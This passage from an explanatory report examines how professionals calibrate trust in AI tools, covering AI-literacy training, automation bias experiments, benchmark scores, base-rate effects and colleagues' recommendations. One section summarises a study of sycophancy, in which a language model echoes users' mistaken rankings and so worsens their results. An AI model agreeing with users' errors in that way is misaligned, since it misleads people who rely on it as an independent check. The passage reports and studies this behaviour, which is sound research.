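The American figures are medians and the Pakistani ones are averages, and the contrast between them may not be due to training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions the American result and adds that recent work suggests stronger benefits when doctors also receive AI-literacy training.

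Part of the contrast comes from the doctors' starting scores. The Pakistani doctors could have gained about 40 points by copying the model's answers, and the Americans only 18. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Pakistani doctors gained 29 of their 40 points and the Americans just 2 of their 18. But the trials also differed in country, date and model, and doctors who are less sure of their own diagnosis may defer more. A course might also raise scores by making professionals accept more advice, both right and wrong, as onboarding A did for weaker professionals in the first section's example.

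Comparing doctors within the American trial also doesn't show whether familiarity with chatbots helps. Doctors who already used chatbots more than once a month scored 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it, while less experienced users scored half a point lower. Both estimates are uncertain, and the first could be anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 16.

### Is a little knowledge dangerous?

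If brief training makes people overconfident, those who know a little about AI might be worse off than those who know nothing. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for this pattern among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether military aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey also scored each person's AI background using a short quiz, their use of AI and programming experience, and how much they had heard about AI.

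People with the lowest background scores changed their answer after the AI's advice 20% of the time. The predicted rate rose to 25% for people with more background and fell to 16% at the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners are confident about AI but unaware of its limits.

The evidence for the fall at the top is thin. The predictions come from a logistic regression, in which a person's background score $b$ affects the probability $p$ of switching as follows, with $c$ standing for everything else in the model:

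$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = c + 1.289\,b - 1.547\,b^2$$

The curve peaks at $b = 1.289 / (2 \times 1.547) \approx 0.42$. More than three-quarters of the participants scored below that, and only 25 of the 9,016 answered both quiz questions correctly. The predicted 16% is for a perfect score of 1, which nobody reached. For the highest actual score, 0.86, the formula gives about 19%.

The switching rate also doesn't account for whether the advice was right, so a low rate could mean healthy scepticism or a refusal to take good advice. And the researchers measured what people knew about AI instead of teaching them about it. People who choose to learn about AI differ from others in many ways, so an employer can't use the curve to predict how a beginners' course will affect its staff.

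In a follow-up, Kahn and colleagues separated the results for right and wrong AI advice. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where all students receive some instruction in working with AI. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer.

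| Share of all disagreements with the AI | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a right answer to follow wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Kept a wrong answer despite right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Each percentage includes disagreements of both kinds, which makes the error rates look lower than they were. When the advice was wrong, an estimated 8.3% of cadets' decisions followed it, compared with 18.2% of the public's, according to the paper's model. The cadets therefore over-relied on the advice about half as often, and they rejected no more good advice than the public did. A good course should reduce over-reliance like this, but both groups still rejected a great deal of advice that would have corrected their mistakes.

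The comparison doesn't show that a course was responsible. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds correct against 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. The public had also taken the survey in 2022, before chatbots became popular. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background. But AI background did not predict who would follow wrong advice, so the study provides no evidence that the AI knowledge it measured protected the cadets. Military training, motivation or the academy's selection of students could all have contributed, and Kahn and colleagues say that they can't prove that training made the difference.

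The cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it described the adviser as still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Trusting a well-tested system more would serve the cadets well at work, but it could not help them in the survey because the researchers had assigned the descriptions without regard to whether the advice was right.

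### Experiments on the lessons themselves

The BCG experiment trained some professionals and not others, then exposed both groups to wrong advice. Most other work on short lessons has involved students or lay people, such as Chiang and Yin's *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022). The findings are mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that AI literacy lessons improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 paper titled *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*.

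*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Participants worked on a ranking problem while talking to an AI over several turns. Their mistakes carried over into the AI's replies, which made its feedback worse and lowered their final scores.

Lessons in prompting and AI literacy helped users get significantly better advice from the AI, which copied their wrong rankings less often. However, their mistakes still spread into its answers in other ways, so the AI was not an independent check on their work.

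If a doctor asks a chatbot for a second opinion and includes a suspected diagnosis in the prompt, the model's agreement is weak evidence, because it may be repeating the doctor's mistake. The usual advice that professionals form an opinion before consulting the AI still makes sense, but it is probably better to leave that opinion out of the prompt. A general course can teach this habit, since it doesn't require knowing where a particular model fails.

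### Warnings at the moment of decision

The BCG experiment and the first three medical trials used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. A current model might solve the clothing case easily. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* acknowledges that a new model can bring any task within AI's abilities. The consultants' 60% therefore doesn't show how people would do on the same case today.

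Better models make fewer errors, but people may catch a smaller share of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An employee who took a course in January and has seen only good answers since may not be looking for mistakes by June.

A newer trial from the Pakistani group tested whether reminders during the work could help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green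 traffic light. The rating averaged assessments by three language models from different families.

Doctors who saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had already received training in AI, so the gain shows that the training had left room for improvement. The traffic light also gave doctors a reason to doubt one recommendation more than another, which no general course can do. Because the trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, it can't show how much each contributed.

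The planted errors may have made the light look more reliable than it would be in a hospital. Other models have a good chance of detecting an error that a researcher has put into a correct recommendation. But if ChatGPT makes the mistake itself, models trained on similar material might make the same one, and the light would then reassure the doctor about a wrong diagnosis. A fairer study would use ChatGPT's own errors and also give the same cases to doctors who had never taken the course.

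## What can a benchmark score tell a professional?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with known answers, which developers use to compare AI systems. Quoting a tool's benchmark score, as the Pakistani group did in its newest trial, is about the easiest form of onboarding, because a vendor can do it in one sentence.

### From a percentage to a label

A single percentage, such as "95% accurate", can be very misleading when most cases are normal. *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm* describes a tool that reads chest X-rays in primary care. The tool was 95% accurate. It correctly cleared 98% of healthy cases (its specificity) but found only 48% of abnormalities (its sensitivity). If these figures pool all of the tool's judgements, the condition being judged was present in only about 6% of them, so a program that never reported anything would have been right about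 94% of the time.

Buyers who compare two models by accuracy can make the same mistake. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* compares versions of a model that screens for opioid misuse. One version was 86.7% accurate and found 87 of the 226 true cases. Another was 83.6% accurate and found 116. A clinic that wants to find people at risk would probably do better with the less accurate version.

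Developers of medical AI tools often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher risk score than a random patient without it. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, point out that the AUC doesn't help a clinician who has just received an alert. It doesn't reflect how common the condition is, or whether one in five patients with a predicted risk of 20% actually has it.

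Comparing a tool with experts gives the reader a scale for judging its score, which the stroke therapists lacked when they struggled to name an acceptable one. Results by type of case show where the tool is strong or weak. Model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, are short documents that developers publish with a model to describe its intended use, its training data and its performance on different groups. The human-AI card in the traffic-light experiment was a simple model card for users.

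Sendak and colleagues designed a one-page "Model Facts" label for clinicians, based on the labels for food and drugs. Their team had built a model that predicts which patients will die in hospital, so that doctors could discuss palliative care early. Then someone asked whether it could help decide who should go to intensive care. The team remembered an older model, which had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk of dying. Their risk was low because hospitals had sent them to intensive care. A hospital that used such a model to decide who needed intensive care might have withheld the treatment that was keeping these patients alive.

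An accuracy figure can't prevent this kind of mistake, because the model may predict deaths accurately and still be wrong for the new purpose. The label therefore has sections for directions and warnings as well as performance. The team's example label, for a model that predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), warns against using the model in intensive care without further evaluation or after a patient's first episode of sepsis. The label also gives the model's performance at the local hospital, and any hospital that adopts the model should produce a new label with its own figures. Sendak and colleagues say the label still needs rigorous testing.

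### How people respond to a stated accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports the best-known experiments on stated accuracy. Crowdworkers read about real speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. After 20 of the 40 dates, they learned how many predictions they and the model had got right so far, but not which ones.

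| Participants | Accuracy stated at the start | Accuracy observed halfway | Effect of the stated figure after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Smaller, but still significant |
| 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% or 100% | Significant at 100%, not at 55% |
| 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Substantial at every level |

In the largest experiment, people who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than those who read 60% or 70%, or who saw no figure. Before people received feedback at the halfway point, the stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often they switched to the model's answer. Afterwards, it explained about 1%. A bonus for correct predictions made no detectable difference.

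All of these people saw the same predictions, but a higher figure made them follow the advice more often. The figures were real. The researchers built four models that scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on a separate test of 500 people but made the same predictions on the 40 dates in the experiment.

The experiments measured how often people followed the model, but not whether they followed it at the right times. The feedback gave participants only totals, so they could adjust their overall trust but couldn't learn which kinds of date the model got wrong. In an exploratory analysis, Yin and colleagues found signs that people compared the model's observed score with their own and trusted it more if it had scored higher, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy.

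Even a score no better than chance can make people trust a tool more. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) tested this by asking people to spot deception, a task where guessing would be right half the time. Participants trusted the machine more when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy. This effect almost disappeared when they also read an explanation of the figure as a frequency, meaning how many times out of a given number the machine is right.

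*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) describes a different kind of explanation that failed. In the study, 281 crowdworkers approved or rejected ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI system's recommendation. One group saw only the recommendation. Another group also read that the system was 75% accurate. The rest read this figure with an analogy comparing the system's reliability to that of a five-day weather forecast, French trains or a Covid vaccine.

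| | Recommendation only | With "75% accurate" | With the figure and an analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 87 | 92 | 102 |
| Correct final decisions | 54% | 55% | 48% |

The figure alone made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance. People who also read an analogy made significantly worse decisions, though their trust ratings and reliance scores didn't differ significantly from the others'. He and colleagues suggest that the analogies made people more aware that the system could be wrong, and so more inclined to decide for themselves. In a follow-up with 248 people, each participant saw all three kinds of analogy, and the analogies again failed to produce appropriate reliance.

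People's opinions of the analogies were a poor guide to how much the analogies helped. They rated the weather forecast analogy as more useful (3.7 out of 5) than the train analogy (2.4), and those who knew the subject of their analogy well felt they understood the system better. But this familiarity had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

A participant who accepted every recommendation would have got 70% of the loans right, well above what any group achieved. He and colleagues think that participants overestimated their own ability. In a pilot, 20 people working without the system averaged only 43% on these cases, which the researchers had chosen to include some very hard ones. Participants in the main experiment never saw that 43%, so even those who read how accurate the system was couldn't tell that they would do better by following its recommendations. The experiment therefore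 tested an accuracy figure alone rather than a benchmark reference, which would have included human performance for comparison.

The result also fits the speed-dating experiments, in which figures of 60% and 70% had about the same effect as no figure. A stronger claim might have changed what people did with the loans, but not necessarily for the better. Participants who were generally inclined to trust automation accepted more of the right advice that contradicted them, but also more of the wrong advice.

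### What happens with professionals?

The speed-dating and loan experiments used lay people, who had no experience to weigh against the number. Yin and colleagues warn that doctors making life-or-death decisions might respond differently. The experiments with professionals have mostly tested other signs of quality.

A confidence score is a model's estimate of how likely it is to be right about a particular case. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested such scores with 28 healthcare professionals diagnosing breast cancer. High scores substantially increased trust, but they also led to over-reliance, which made the diagnoses less accurate. A confidence score ought to be more useful than a benchmark average because it can differ from case to case, but it does harm if it is high when the model is wrong.

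Citations can have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and with a language model.

| | All advice | Advice without a citation | Advice with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice after a wrong answer (RAIR) | 64% | 34% | 77% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 65% | 92% | 35% |

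Advice with citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole gap. But the pattern resembles onboarding A in the first section's example, where people accepted more advice, both right and wrong. The physicians' accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because the model gave them far more helpful corrections than harmful ones. A hospital that published only those two figures would accurately tell its staff the average benefit, but not that physicians often abandoned right answers.

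The West Point cadets also followed an adviser more readily when the survey described it as extensively tested. None of these three studies tested the effect of a benchmark score, but they suggest that professionals accept more advice when they see signs of quality, and that this improves decisions only if those signs accompany good advice more often than bad.

### When 90% means 32%

An accurate benchmark score can still mislead professionals whose cases differ from the test cases. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. The developer tests it on 1,000 scans, half of which show the disease. The tool flags 500 scans, and 450 of them show the disease. A hospital then uses it on 1,000 scans, 5% of which show the disease. This time the tool flags 140 scans, and only 45 of them show the disease.

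| | Developer's test | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with the disease | 500 | 50 |
| Correct alerts | 450 | 45 |
| False alerts | 50 | 95 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 90% | 32% |
| Share of all-clears that are right | 90% | 99.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The tool is exactly as good in both places, but the hospital has many more healthy patients who can set off false alerts. If $p$ is the share of cases that have the disease, then

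$$\text{share of alerts that are right} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

A doctor who expects nine in ten alerts to be right will over-rely on them at this hospital. After a few weeks of false alerts, the doctor may decide that the vendor lied and start to ignore the tool, including its all-clears, which are more reliable there than in the test.

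Test sets often contain far more disease than ordinary practice. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a study of AI that looks for bleeding in the skull, 235 of the 375 patients (63%) had a bleed. At that rate, 94% of the invented tool's alerts would be right.

Radiologists who use such a tool every day can have a very different impression of it. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely for an American network. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared their tool. Only 18% of the radiologists thought that false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable, and 32% agreed that it found most bleeds. About half trusted it when its result matched their own reading,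 and 3% when it didn't. The survey collected opinions and didn't measure the tool's performance, so it can't show whether the radiologists were right. Del Gaizo and colleagues point to the "accuracy paradox", in which a tool with good test results seems inaccurate because bleeds are so rare that most of its alerts are false.

The invented hospital shows why such distrust can be reasonable. Suppose its radiologists find 45 of the 50 diseased scans and correctly clear all 950 healthy ones. If the tool's errors are unrelated to theirs, it will flag, on average, 4.5 of the 5 diseased scans they miss, along with 95 healthy ones. Only about one in 22 of the alerts that contradict a radiologist will be right. Accepting all of these alerts would mean reporting disease on 95 healthy scans, but dismissing them all would lose almost all of the tool's benefit, because its other 40.5 correct alerts only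 confirm what the radiologists have already seen. It is therefore sensible for radiologists to look at a scan again when the tool contradicts them.

Adjusting for how common the disease is doesn't solve the whole problem, because sensitivity and specificity can change too. A tool will find a larger share of the bleeds in a test set if most of them are large and obvious. Several radiologists in the survey commented that their tool mainly found the obvious ones. Many also complained that harmless calcium deposits or flaws in the image set off false alerts, which would lower specificity at any hospital where such deposits or flaws are common.

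Few professionals get help with this kind of calculation. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, says radiologists must often interpret performance figures without adequate advice, and calls this a "buyer beware" approach.

### People who choose models for a living

People who work with benchmarks professionally don't take the scores at face value either. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided not to, for *More than Marketing*. Eight worked in research, eight in product roles and three in policy. Only one was a nurse, so the interviews mostly reflect the views of people who build, study or choose models, not those of the eventual users.

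All of them used scores to compare models. Researchers often treated a better score as success in itself. People in product and policy roles wanted to know whether a model was good enough for a particular job, which they couldn't learn from a ranking. One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but doesn't help much in judging which of two people is healthier.

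Benchmark scores served mainly to rule models out. A bad score could end a project, but a good one rarely persuaded anyone to launch a product. This makes sense if the test is easier or tidier than the job, because a model that fails the test will probably fail at the job too. A professional can reason the same way if the low score is for the current version of the tool and the test resembles the work.

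The fit between test and task mattered most. Speech recognition developers were satisfied with their benchmarks, which measure the share of words a system gets wrong, because that is very close to what users care about. A researcher in medical AI had found that multiple-choice scores didn't predict performance in the clinic well. Hardy and colleagues also cite a study of five AI tools at an American hospital, all of which performed worse than their test accuracy had led people to expect. Many interviewees had therefore built their own tests or had people try the model. A professional can do the same on a small scale by running a tool on past cases.

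### What the scores of 2026 leave open

The choice of test can greatly change how good a model looks. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, declared that tier saturated, meaning that scores are now too high to separate the best models.

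The same model scored only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025. The benchmark gives AI systems real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

An employee who has seen only the mathematics score might hand a whole project to GPT-6 Astra and barely check the result. One who has seen only the freelance score might not ask it for help with a calculation it would almost certainly get right. Neither score describes the employee's own work. The 41.3% is an average over many projects, so Claude Fable 5.2's chance of success on any given one may be higher or lower. It also measures the AI working alone. Some of the failures may be drafts a professional could fix in ten minutes,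 and others may be useless.

These figures also go out of date quickly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% in October 2025. A company that put that number in its training slides and never updated them would now be teaching its staff to under-rely on AI.

Comparisons with experts need the same care. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The AI's lead shrank from 47 points to 33, mainly because the physicians did better.

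When a doctor and an AI tool disagree, the important question for the doctor is which of them is more likely to be right. The table shows this for cases where exactly one of them is right, assuming their errors are unrelated. The last row is an invented example of routine cases that a doctor nearly always gets right.

| | AI | Doctor | How often the AI is the one who is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases | 83% | 36% | 90% |
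| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 82% |
| Invented routine cases | 80% | 95% | 17% |

The advice to a doctor changes from siding with the AI to trusting their own judgment, even though the AI's accuracy is almost the same. The AI might well be more than 80% accurate on routine cases, but we can't confirm that from Microsoft's figures.

*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, suggests seven questions to ask before trusting an AI tool, among them whether the study included patients like one's own and what the researchers compared the tool with. A family doctor who asks these about Microsoft's study will notice that the patients were simulated and that the hardest cases came from a medical journal, which is unlikely to publish ordinary ones. A specialist will notice that the study compared the AI with generalists. Another question is what decision the tool will change.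 Microsoft's study compared the AI with physicians, so its scores don't show how well physicians would do with it. In the American trial with GPT-4, doctors who had access to the model did much worse than the model did alone.

### The best case for benchmark references

A more useful reference would break down the results by type of case and compare the tool with the professionals who will actually use it. Suppose that a hospital tests a tool and its own doctors on 1,000 past cases:

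| | Tool | Local doctors | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 routine cases | 95% | 88% | Tool |
| 200 unusual cases | 60% | 85% | Doctors |
| All 1,000 cases | 88% | 87.4% | Hardly any difference |

Doctors would be right 93% of the time if they followed the tool on routine cases and their own judgement on unusual ones, although the bottom row alone suggests that it makes no difference which they follow. A sceptical doctor can see from the table that ignoring the tool on routine cases loses 7 correct decisions in every 100, and an enthusiast can see that following it on unusual cases loses 25. The table therefore corrects both too much doubt and too much faith in the tool, which a single percentage can't do.

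Comparing a tool with local experts also helps professionals judge how serious its failures are. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, a 2026 paper on breast screening, argues that AI performance figures are not enough on their own. If the AI misses a cancer, it matters whether the radiologist would have found it. A doctor who hears that a tool misses one cancer in ten may refuse to use it, but may reconsider after learning that the department's radiologists miss as many.

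The strongest evidence from professionals is the pathologists' rule about grade groups 1 and 2. The rule came from a comparison of this kind, but the study didn't isolate its effect. A direct test would give some doctors the full table and others only its bottom row, then count how often each group accepted right and wrong advice.

To produce such a table, a hospital needs enough cases of each type. With 200 unusual cases, the tool's 60% has a margin of error of about 7 points. With only 20, the margin is about 21 points, and the tool might be nearly as good as the doctors. The doctors in the comparison also need the information they would have at work, such as the patient's history, or they will look worse than they are. Users also have to be able to recognise an unusual case before they know the answer.

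Even then, the table can only help a doctor decide which types of case to rely on the tool for. The tool is still right on 120 of the 200 unusual cases, so a doctor who always overrides it on those will reject some advice that would have corrected a mistake. To identify that advice, the doctor has to examine each case.

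## Do demonstrations and colleagues' recommendations make trust more accurate?

Few employers have figures comparing a tool with their own staff on each type of case. Most professionals instead learn about a new tool by watching someone use it or asking a colleague who already does. A demonstration shows a benefit more concretely than a percentage does. A colleague's recommendation substitutes for tests that a busy person has no time to run, and the colleague knows the local patients, software and deadlines better than a vendor does.

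Research on how technologies spread has long treated both demonstrations and colleagues' recommendations as important. The sociologist Everett Rogers, whose theory of the diffusion of innovations dates from 1962, argued that people adopt an innovation faster when they can see its results, which he called observability. The unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, a widely used model from 2003, includes social influence, meaning how strongly a person feels that people who matter to them want them to use a system.

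Researchers built these models to predict adoption. *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, for example, uses an older model of the same family to relate 142 fighter pilots' use of a safety system to how useful and easy to use they found it. A demonstration that doubles a tool's use counts as a success in such a model, even if much of the extra use is over-reliance.

### How much does one good demonstration prove?

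Suppose a buyer thinks a tool's accuracy is equally likely to be 95% or 60%, and then sees the tool succeed on some cases. How much the buyer learns depends on who chose them.

| What the buyer sees | Chance of this if the tool is 95% accurate | Chance if it is 60% accurate | Chance that the tool is the 95% one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A success that the vendor picked after trying ten cases | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 50% |
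| A success on one random case | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| Five successes on five random cases | 77% | 8% | 91% |

A vendor who tries ten cases will nearly always find one that works, so one successful demonstration proves almost nothing. Five cases from the buyer's own files are much more informative. But if all five are routine, they don't show how the tool handles unusual ones.

### Pilots and the stories of saved aircraft

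A US Air Force safety system takes control of an F-16 fighter and pulls it up when it is about to hit the ground. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises surveys and interviews with F-16 pilots, carried out between 2015 and 2018.

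| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust in the system | "Moderate at best" | Moderate to high | Very high |
| Pilots who had experienced an activation | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, some units flew with it switched off, and good and bad stories about it circulated. Attitudes shifted decisively in the second year, when the system saved a student pilot and a video proved it. *Automation saves another pilot*, from the private pilots' association AOPA, describes declassified cockpit footage of such a rescue, in which a trainee lost consciousness and the aircraft avoided the ground by itself. By the third year, Lyons reports, the student's video had become "kind of legendary", and another save, of a student and an instructor, had won over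 the remaining doubters.

These stories are better evidence than most testimonials, because when an aircraft is diving with an unconscious pilot, there is little doubt that it would have crashed without the system. Pilots also mainly have to decide whether to leave the system on, and its overall record matters most for that decision. They don't have to judge each manoeuvre as a piece of advice.

However, the summary doesn't compare pilots' trust with the system's performance in different situations. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, concluded from the first year's interviews that pilots generally trusted it appropriately, with a healthy scepticism. If moderate trust was appropriate then, very high trust two years later was appropriate only if the system had improved or pilots had learned more about it. Engineers did use the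 findings to improve the system, and pilots did learn about it in training, where they also practised a similar recovery that they could trigger themselves. The study therefore can't show how much of the rise in trust came from the stories, or whether trust rose by the right amount.

A count of saves also leaves out unnecessary activations. Pilots worried about a new problem of this kind in the second year, and a fix was still pending in the third, when trust was already very high. Lyons reports that pilots found the problem understandable and predictable, so they at least seem to have known about this limit.

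How pilots explained the early errors also mattered. Ho and colleagues found that the pilots attributed faults to hardware rather than the system itself. They may have been right, but the experiment with camouflaged soldiers showed that an explanation for errors can also make people trust a poor tool.

Publicity can raise trust whether it is too low or already too high. *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, a news item from Wright-Patterson AFB, mentions an article about a save over Syria and adds that researchers hoped to see more like it as they worked to improve trust and reliance. The researchers also wanted to reduce whatever undermines calibration, and articles about false activations would have been just as useful for that.

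### A department head's word

For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses at an American community hospital that used TREWS, a system that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis. Many had begun using it because a colleague or department head endorsed it, or because they had seen how its developers built and tested it. They also built trust by watching how it behaved with different patients.

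None of the clinicians fully understood the model. It had learned combinations of risk factors from past patients, but some thought it checked whether measurements had passed fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert did. They used it anyway. But a clinician who misunderstands a tool can pass on that misunderstanding when recommending it.

Doctors can learn from a colleague's endorsement that a system's alerts deserve attention, but they usually don't learn how often the alerts are right. Over two years at five hospitals, the sepsis alert system TREWS detected 82% of sepsis cases, and 38% of the alerts that clinicians evaluated concerned patients with confirmed sepsis. A doctor who assumes the alerts are usually right because the department head backs the system will be wrong about most of them. If the doctor also assumes that patients without an alert don't have sepsis, they will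 overlook the 18% of cases the system misses. Colleagues are unlikely to mention those cases, because no alert drew their attention to them.

The interviewed doctors said they followed their own judgement when they disagreed with TREWS, which is sensible with a system like this. The study didn't test whether they overrode it in the right cases. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of alerts, which shows high adoption but doesn't establish whether they relied on the system appropriately.

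Before the launch, the deployment team also looked for "clinical champions", respected staff who promote a new tool to colleagues. Henry and colleagues didn't compare departments with and without a champion, so we can't tell from the interviews whether champions increased use or improved decisions. The team also explained the system at staff meetings, changed it in response to feedback and delayed its alerts until there were symptoms that doctors could verify. These measures may have contributed more to the high adoption than anyone's endorsement did.

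### Who is qualified to recommend a tool?

Merlin is a free phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. *Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 of its users, seven of whom knew a lot about birds. Most said the app seemed to be right nine or ten times out of ten. Many trusted it because the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, a respected research centre, had developed it. One user who knew little about birds assumed that an app with so many users must be fairly accurate.

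Reputation gave users a general level of trust, but they needed knowledge of birds to decide which answers to accept. Users with that knowledge were suspicious when the app named a species rare in the area, or one from a group that even ornithologists find hard to tell apart. One expert never recorded a bird the app had identified by sound unless they could confirm it themselves. Some novices had no way of checking the app's answers. One said the app had been perfect as far as they knew, but that they didn't know enough to notice a mistake.

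A novice could sincerely recommend an app, but the recommendation would be almost no evidence of the app's accuracy. The more someone needs a tool because they lack expertise, the less reliable their praise of its answers is. They can still give useful advice about whether it is quick or easy to use.

Kim and colleagues note that people who had stopped using the app, or never started, might have answered differently. All the clinicians in the TREWS interviews had used it for at least six months. Workplace testimonials have the same bias, because people who gave up on a tool rarely volunteer to demonstrate it. The stroke therapists wanted good reports from several hospitals, but those reports could all come from satisfied users.

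Three invented examples show how an honest colleague can give a misleading impression:

| What distorts the report | Accuracy the colleague reports | Accuracy the listener should expect |
|---|---|---|
| The colleague notices only a quarter of the tool's errors | 95% | 80% |
| People who see three or more errors in their first ten cases stop using the tool | 87%, on average | 80% |
| The colleague handles mostly routine cases and the listener mostly unusual ones | 91.5% | 70.5% |

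In the example with unnoticed errors, the tool makes 20 mistakes in 100 cases and the colleague sees five of them, so the colleague overestimates its accuracy. Visible successes add to the overestimate, because people talk about the times the tool corrected a diagnosis but can't talk about errors that nobody found.

In the next example, everyone notices every error, but about a third of users happen to see so many in their first ten cases that they give up. The remaining users have seen an average of 1.3 errors in ten cases instead of the expected two. They describe their experience accurately, but a listener who could also talk to the users who gave up would hear from them that the tool was right in 65% of cases.

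In the hospital example from the discussion of benchmarks, the tool was right in 95% of routine cases and 60% of unusual ones, while doctors were right in 88% and 85%. If 90% of a colleague's cases are routine, the tool is right in 91.5% of all the colleague's cases. If only 30% of the listener's cases are routine, the tool is right in 70.5% of the listener's cases, whereas the listener would be right in about 86% without it. A listener who accepted all the tool's advice because of the colleague's recommendation would therefore make about 15 more mistakes in every 100 cases.

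### What developers learn from each other's failures

Colleagues can also warn each other about a tool. In *It would work for me too*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied what developers learn from online communities by interviewing 17 people who had read or written posts about code generation tools on sites such as Reddit, YouTube and GitHub. The title comes from a developer who decided to try GitHub Copilot after watching a video of someone using it.

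Developers asked to see the tool fail as well as succeed, on realistic projects with many files and on a variety of tasks and programming languages. One watched a video of good and bad results from the tool Kite and concluded that it would not write whole files. Another had trouble with Kite in a project that used several programming languages, learned from other users that it handled some languages poorly, and decided to stick to one language. A third began to spend more time checking code after reading about a security breach that Copilot's code had caused.

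People need these kinds of information for calibrated trust, and a benchmark score contains none of them. A community of users can find a weakness that the developer never tested for and describe it in terms that other users understand. In some discussions, people posted a tool's strange suggestions with the prompt and the surrounding code, and tried to work out what had gone wrong. The warning about programming languages resembles the pathologists' rule about grade groups because both concern cases that users can recognise before they see the tool's answer.

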